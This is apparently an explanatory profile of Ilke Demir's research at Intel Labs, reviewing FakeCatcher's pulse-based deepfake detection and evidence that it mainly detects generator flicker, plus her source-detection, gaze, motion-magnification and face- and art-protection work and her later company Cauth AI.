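A more basic objection is that pulse-based detectors may work for reasons that have little to do with blood flow. *On Using rPPG Signals for DeepFake Detection* (D'Amelio, Lanzarotti and colleagues, 2023) found in experiments on face swaps that information about the heart may play only a limited role in uncompressed videos. In compressed videos, heart-rate frequencies contributed significantly, which surprised the researchers.

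*Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq and Aldwairi, November 2026) reports a more damaging set of experiments on talking-face fakes, which animate one still photograph to match a voice. Such a fake has no driver video from which to inherit a pulse, so it should be the easiest target for a pulse-based detector. Harraq and Aldwairi trained a small network on the kind of colour signal that FakeCatcher uses in its maps. It reached an AUC of 0.998 on both the face and the background, where there is no skin. A program built to extract the pulse did worse, at 0.869.

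The network was responding to flicker, meaning small colour changes from one frame to the next. When Harraq and Aldwairi smoothed away changes faster than 8 hertz, 97% of the fakes passed as real. When they instead added an artificial pulse to the fakes, the share that passed rose only from 2.0% to 2.5%. They also used an animation program to recreate real videos from their first frames, which introduced the same kind of flicker. The flicker barely appeared when they rebuilt each frame from itself.

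Their detectors had also learned to recognise where a video came from. After training on Celeb-DF++, a newer version of Celeb-DF, the face detector classified 99.1% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake. A detector with this fault would misclassify genuine footage from unfamiliar cameras, which, like pixelation, could explain the BBC's result.

Harraq and Aldwairi did not test FakeCatcher. The only published pulse-based detector they ran, DeepFakesON-Phys, scored 0.575 on talking-face fakes, barely better than guessing, although its developers had reported 0.999 on Celeb-DF. On face swaps, which leave the real background in place, Harraq and Aldwairi's own colour signal scored 0.888 on the face and 0.720 on the background. Some of what it detected was therefore specific to the face, though most of it was still above the heart-rate range.

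The 2020 FakeCatcher paper contains a similar warning. Demir and her co-authors split the signals by frequency and repeated the test on pairs of videos. The test identified the real video in 88.51% of pairs using the range that covers most heart rates (63 to 182 beats a minute), and in 94.92% using frequencies above 281 beats a minute, which are too fast for a normal pulse. The researchers had deliberately left noise in the signals because it contained traces of the generator. They did not run the detector on whole frames, a comparison that later proved revealing, because they reasoned that the background has no biological signal.

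FakeCatcher probably detects flicker and other traces of the generator at least as much as blood flow. It could still be useful, since a detector can be right for a reason its designers did not expect. After training on FaceForensics++, it scored 84.51% on its designers' own collection, which also suggests that it learned more than to recognise a video's source. By contrast, the colour-signal detector that Harraq and Aldwairi trained on talking-face fakes scored only 0.504 on FaceForensics++.

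## What else did Demir do at Intel Labs, and what is Demir's role now?

Demir moved from Intel Studios to Intel Labs, the company's research arm, and led its Trusted Media research programme. It covered deepfake detection, provenance (records of a file's origin and later edits) and the protection of people's likeness and work.

Demir filed a series of patents on deepfake detection between January and September 2021, according to an Intel campaign's entry for Cannes Lions, an advertising festival. The entry still calls Demir a senior research scientist, Demir's title at Intel Studios. By November 2022 Demir was a senior staff research scientist at Intel Labs, according to Biometric Update's *A big name enters the battle against deepfake threat*. TechCamp gives the same title and adds that Demir led the Trusted Media team.

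### Which program made the fake?

FakeCatcher only sorts videos into real and fake. Demir's next project with Umur Ciftci and Lijun Yin was source detection, or identifying which model generated a deepfake. An investigator could use this to link several fakes to the same model.

Generators leave faint traces, called residuals, in their videos. In *How Do the Hearts of Deep Fakes Beat?*, Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2020) proposed that each generator's residuals distort the pulse signals differently. They turned each 64-frame segment, about two seconds of video, into an image much like FakeCatcher's PPG maps. A neural network then sorted these images into five classes, one for real videos and one for each of four generators in the FaceForensics++ collection.

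The system classified 93.39% of test videos correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy by class ranged from 81.9% for the generator NeuralTextures to 97.3% for real videos, with an average of 91.6%. The paper describes the classes as equal in size, in which case the average should match the overall figure, so the team may have tested fewer NeuralTextures videos than planned. The abstract also says that the system detects fakes with 97.29% accuracy, but in the paper's tables that number is the share of real videos recognised as real.

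Source detection is meant to find traces of the generator, so the doubt about whether such detectors measure a pulse matters less. When Ciftci and colleagues removed the biological signals, accuracy fell only to 88.77%.

New generators are a bigger problem. The network tended to classify fakes from generators it had not seen in training as "real", a class the researchers describe as "chaotic" because it has no signature of its own. They also tried the system without that class, as a second step after another detector has found a fake. The network then can't label a fake as real, but it has to pick one of the four generators it knows, so it always misidentifies the source of fakes from a fifth. Developers therefore have to keep adding generators. This worked well in the one case the team tried. After training on 1,000 fakes from Celeb-DF, the system identified 92.17% of that collection's test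 fakes.

### Eyes and small movements

Demir and Ciftci (who also spells the name Çiftçi) next studied the eyes. When a person looks at something, both eyes point at it. A deepfake generator draws each eye without calculating where it points, so the two lines of sight may never meet. In *Where Do Deep Fakes Look?*, Demir and Çiftçi (2021) extended a line from each pupil and measured how close the two lines came to each other. They combined this with the size and colour of the irises and pupils, and tracked how all the measurements changed over 32 frames.

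Their detector classified 92.48% of videos correctly on FaceForensics++, but only 80% on the collection of online videos where FakeCatcher had reached 91.07%. It classified less than 60% correctly for videos from Face2Face and NeuralTextures, two generators that leave the eyes unaltered. The 92.48% is puzzling because those two programs made half the fakes in FaceForensics++, though the test may have included few of their videos.

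The gaze detector is more useful alongside FakeCatcher. Demir and Çiftçi show a fake that FakeCatcher missed and the gaze detector caught, and a real video of someone in heavy make-up that only the gaze detector classified as real. They also say that the gaze detector's performance fell by just 0.37 percentage points under strong blur, but that was its best result in the blur test, and it fell by 6.6 points under medium blur. Intel combined the two approaches; its product page, *Certified Human*, mentions detection based on eyes and gaze alongside FakeCatcher.

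The third method uses motion magnification, a technique that exaggerates movements too small to see. This brings out the movement of facial muscles in a real video, but mostly amplifies the generator's noise in a fake one. In *How Do Deepfakes Move?*, Çiftçi and Demir (2022) doubled the small movements in short clips and trained a network to recognise the generator from the result. The network identified the source of 97.17% of videos in FaceForensics++, which by then had five generators, and 94.03% in a second collection, FakeAVCeleb.

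Çiftçi and Demir report a gain of 3.48 points over the pulse method. The figure they use for the older method, 93.69%, matches a test in the 2020 paper that included fakes from Celeb-DF, so the two methods were probably not tested on the same videos. The system again did worst on real videos, attributing 9% of those in FaceForensics++ to a generator.

They also checked whether accuracy depended on who was in the video. It was lowest for Asian women, at 84.21%, and highest for American men, at 97.44%. These percentages are consistent with groups of about 38 videos, which would mean six errors for Asian women and one for American men. That is too little evidence to establish a bias, but it is a reason to run a larger test.

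### My Face My Choice

Trusted Media's protection work used the same technology as the deepfakes. On a social network, anyone can upload a photo of a party, and the other guests have little say. Removing a tag removes the name, but a face recognition company can still collect the face. In *My Face My Choice*, Çiftçi, Yuksek and Demir (2022) designed a system that replaces the face of anyone who has not agreed to appear with the face of a person who doesn't exist.

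The system first turns each face into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. It then compares the embedding with those of 10,000 computer-generated faces and looks for one that is very different but of roughly the same age and gender. A generated face qualifies if its distance d from the original satisfies

d > d_max − σ

where d_max is the distance of the furthest generated face and σ is the standard deviation of all the distances. If the furthest face is at 1.5 and σ is 0.1, for example, the system picks at random among the faces beyond 1.4. A face-swapping program called SimSwap then puts the new face into the photo and keeps the original expression, head position and lighting.

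The researchers propose three ways to decide who sees a real face:

- The uploader decides, and the uploader's device deletes the original photo.
- Each person decides by accepting or refusing a tag. The platform has to keep the original in case someone changes their mind.
- Each person sets rules for different viewers, so that friends see the real face and strangers see a fake.

The second and third options give people more control over their own faces but require more trust in the platform, which then stores real faces.

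To test the system, the team altered 1,282 faces in 193 party photos and asked seven face recognition programs whether the original and altered faces belonged to the same person. The table gives the share of altered faces that each program still matched.

| Program | Still matched |
|---|---|
| FaceNet512 | 16% |
| OpenFace | 23% |
| FaceNet | 34% |
| DLib | 45% |
| ArcFace | 45% |
| DeepID | 55% |
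| DeepFace | 55% |
| Average | 39% |

Çiftçi and colleagues describe this as a 61% reduction in accuracy, which assumes that the programs would have matched every unaltered face. A 39% match rate is still high for a privacy tool, since if ten people in a photo refuse to appear, a typical program could match about four of them to another picture. The risk from a large search may be lower, because finding a stranger among millions of faces is harder than comparing two pictures.

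Before the swap, the programs confused the generated faces with the originals only 2% of the time, so most of the remaining likeness comes from the swap rather than the choice of replacement face. The swap has to preserve much of the original face for the photo to look natural. The reductions for the seven programs average 62%, though a supplement to the paper reports a 77% reduction for another way of choosing replacements.

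The system can also miss small faces and faces turned to the side. It cannot help if someone posts the original photo elsewhere or if a name badge identifies the person. In the interview with TechChannel, Demir said that no platform was using the system yet and invited interested companies to get in touch. Demir preferred fake faces to pixelation or emojis because neural networks can sometimes reverse pixelation, and people enjoy photos less when an emoji covers a face.

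### My Art My Choice

The second protection tool is for artists who want to show work online without letting image generators imitate it. Rhodes, Bhagat and colleagues (2023), in *My Art My Choice*, trained a network to make small changes to a picture that disrupt a generator. For a picture I and a generator M, it looks for a change δ that makes

‖M(I + δ) − M(I)‖

as large as possible, while keeping δ below a limit that depends on the artist. A higher limit gives more protection but distorts the picture more, and at the strongest setting the result no longer looks like the original.

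On a collection of paintings, the protected pictures had a structural similarity of 0.87 to the originals, where 1 means identical, but the generator's outputs from the two versions had a similarity of only 0.26. On faces, the outputs were fairly similar, at 0.73, which makes the tool less convincing as a defence against deepfakes.

The design assumes that the person copying the art doesn't know about the protection. Rhodes and colleagues found that heavy blur weakened the protection. A year later, Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested popular tools of this type (*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, 2024) and found that simple methods, such as enlarging the image with standard software, could defeat all of them. They chose tools with millions of downloads, so My Art My Choice was probably not among them, but it works on the same principle. Oak Ridge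 National Laboratory describes My Art My Choice as "protecting content from being stolen", which is too strong. Rhodes and colleagues call it an interim tool until the law catches up.

### Did Demir build Trusted Media alone?

Both of the laboratory's biographies say that Demir "single-handedly" built Trusted Media. The papers don't support this as a description of the research. Ciftci co-wrote all five papers described above, as well as FakeCatcher, and is first author on the preprints of three of them. Yin co-wrote one of the five, and Gokturk Yuksek of Binghamton University co-wrote another. The US National Science Foundation partly funded the 2020 work on source detection.

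The claim is stronger if limited to Intel. Demir was the only Intel author on four of the five papers, and Anthony Rhodes of Intel Labs joined Demir on the fifth. Demir may well have started the programme alone and persuaded the company to support it. Turning the research into a product took more people. Demir told TechChannel that "my team at Intel" built the real-time platform, and the Cannes Lions entry credits "multiple teams" with expertise from video encoding to high-performance computing.

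### Detection now, provenance later

Demir considers detection necessary in the short term but expects provenance to matter more in the long term. In the TechChannel interview, Demir describes a deepfake that contains hidden information about who made it, with which model, for what purpose and with whose consent. A viewer's software would read this information and show that the video is synthetic but legitimate. Until then, Demir would like news sites and social media to show a detector's confidence next to each video.

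This position follows from Demir's view that deepfakes can do good if the people in them agree. Demir's favourite example is a documentary about persecuted LGBTQ people that gave the speakers new faces, so viewers could see their emotions without learning who they were. Other examples are film dubbing that matches the lips to the new language, and online therapy in which the patient stays anonymous. Demir also wants laws that make agreements about the use of a person's likeness enforceable.

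Demir also worries that deepfakes cast doubt on genuine video, because someone caught on camera can call the recording a fake. Demir traces this concern to a UCLA workshop on the social, legal and psychological effects of deepfakes. The workshop probably led to *Deep Fakery*, a white paper that Demir and others published through a UCLA institute in January 2020. FakeCatcher has a record of labeling many real videos as fake, and showing those labels beside the videos would add to the doubt that concerns Demir.

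Demir's published work on provenance is harder to find than the work on detection, and none of the five papers builds the kind of record that Demir described. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's biography, Demir contributes to global standards through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that writes a technical standard for attaching signed records of origin to media files. Intel helped found C2PA, so Demir may have taken part on the company's behalf, but the biography doesn't include details of the contribution.

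### Lectureships and an advertising prize

Two of Demir's honours are for public speaking rather than for a particular discovery. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, lists Demir among its Distinguished Speakers, whom organisations can request for events. Demir offers a 50-minute lecture, *Embattling for a Deep Fake Dystopia*, in English or Turkish, on detecting fakes through pulse and gaze and on finding their source. Demir is also an Industry Distinguished Lecturer of the IEEE, a professional society for engineers.

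Demir has given more than 150 talks, according to ORNL, and has taught several courses for TechCamp, a US government training programme. TechCamp describes a session in which participants try out AI generators, suggest videos to run through detectors and practise spotting fakes by eye.

The other two honours relate to Intel's detector. Demir was a finalist in the DEG EnTech Awards, which an entertainment industry group gives for technology. Oak Ridge National Laboratory links this recognition to the release of the real-time platform.

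The Cannes Lions Gold went to Certified Human, an advertising campaign that the agency Dentsu Creative made for Intel. According to its entry in the archive of Cannes Lions (2023), the campaign aimed to improve Intel's reputation by showing technology buyers what its Xeon processors could do. The campaign also won a Silver at another advertising competition, the Gerety Awards. The credits in Gerety Awards' *Certified Human* list Demir alongside Lama Nachman, who directed an Intel research lab, and Intel's marketing managers.

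ORNL's shorter biography lists the Gold among Demir's own honours, but the longer one more accurately credits Demir with contributing to the campaign. The festival's jury judged the advertisement, not whether the detector worked. The 2025 experiments later contradicted the campaign's claim that even the most advanced deepfakes cannot replicate the signals of blood flow.

### Cauth AI

Demir probably left Intel in 2025 or shortly before. A 2025 biography from the Open Source Forum credits Demir with building the Trusted Media programme but lists no current job. The undated podcast page *Dr. Ilke Demir, Ph.D*, by Pastor and Demir, says Demir "most recently" worked at Intel. Demir was founder and chief executive of Cauth AI by the time of a workshop at the 2026 WACV computer vision conference.

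The workshop's page on ORNL's website names no product or customer, so it is unclear whether Cauth AI sells detection tools, provenance tools or something else.

It is also unclear what Intel did with Trusted Media and FakeCatcher after Demir left. In a campaign entry for Cannes Lions, advertisers said that a cyber security firm was deploying the detector and that a major news platform would add it before the 2024 elections. They named neither company and were writing to win a prize, so the entry is weak evidence that anyone used the system for long.

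Demir's keynote at the 2026 workshop, "Can You Still Trust the Eye in the Sky?", was about satellite images, which Demir had also worked with at Facebook. According to the abstract, anyone with a consumer graphics card can now fabricate a convincing satellite image, and people have used such images to spread false information about wars. dblp lists a 2023 conference paper by Demir and Ciftci on detecting fake satellite images.

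The talk recommends a layered defence, in which detectors look for signs of forgery while watermarks and provenance records protect genuine images from the start. Its open problems include how well people can judge satellite images and how to handle multispectral data. Many satellites record infrared and other bands as well as visible light, so a detector has to check much more than it would in an ordinary picture.
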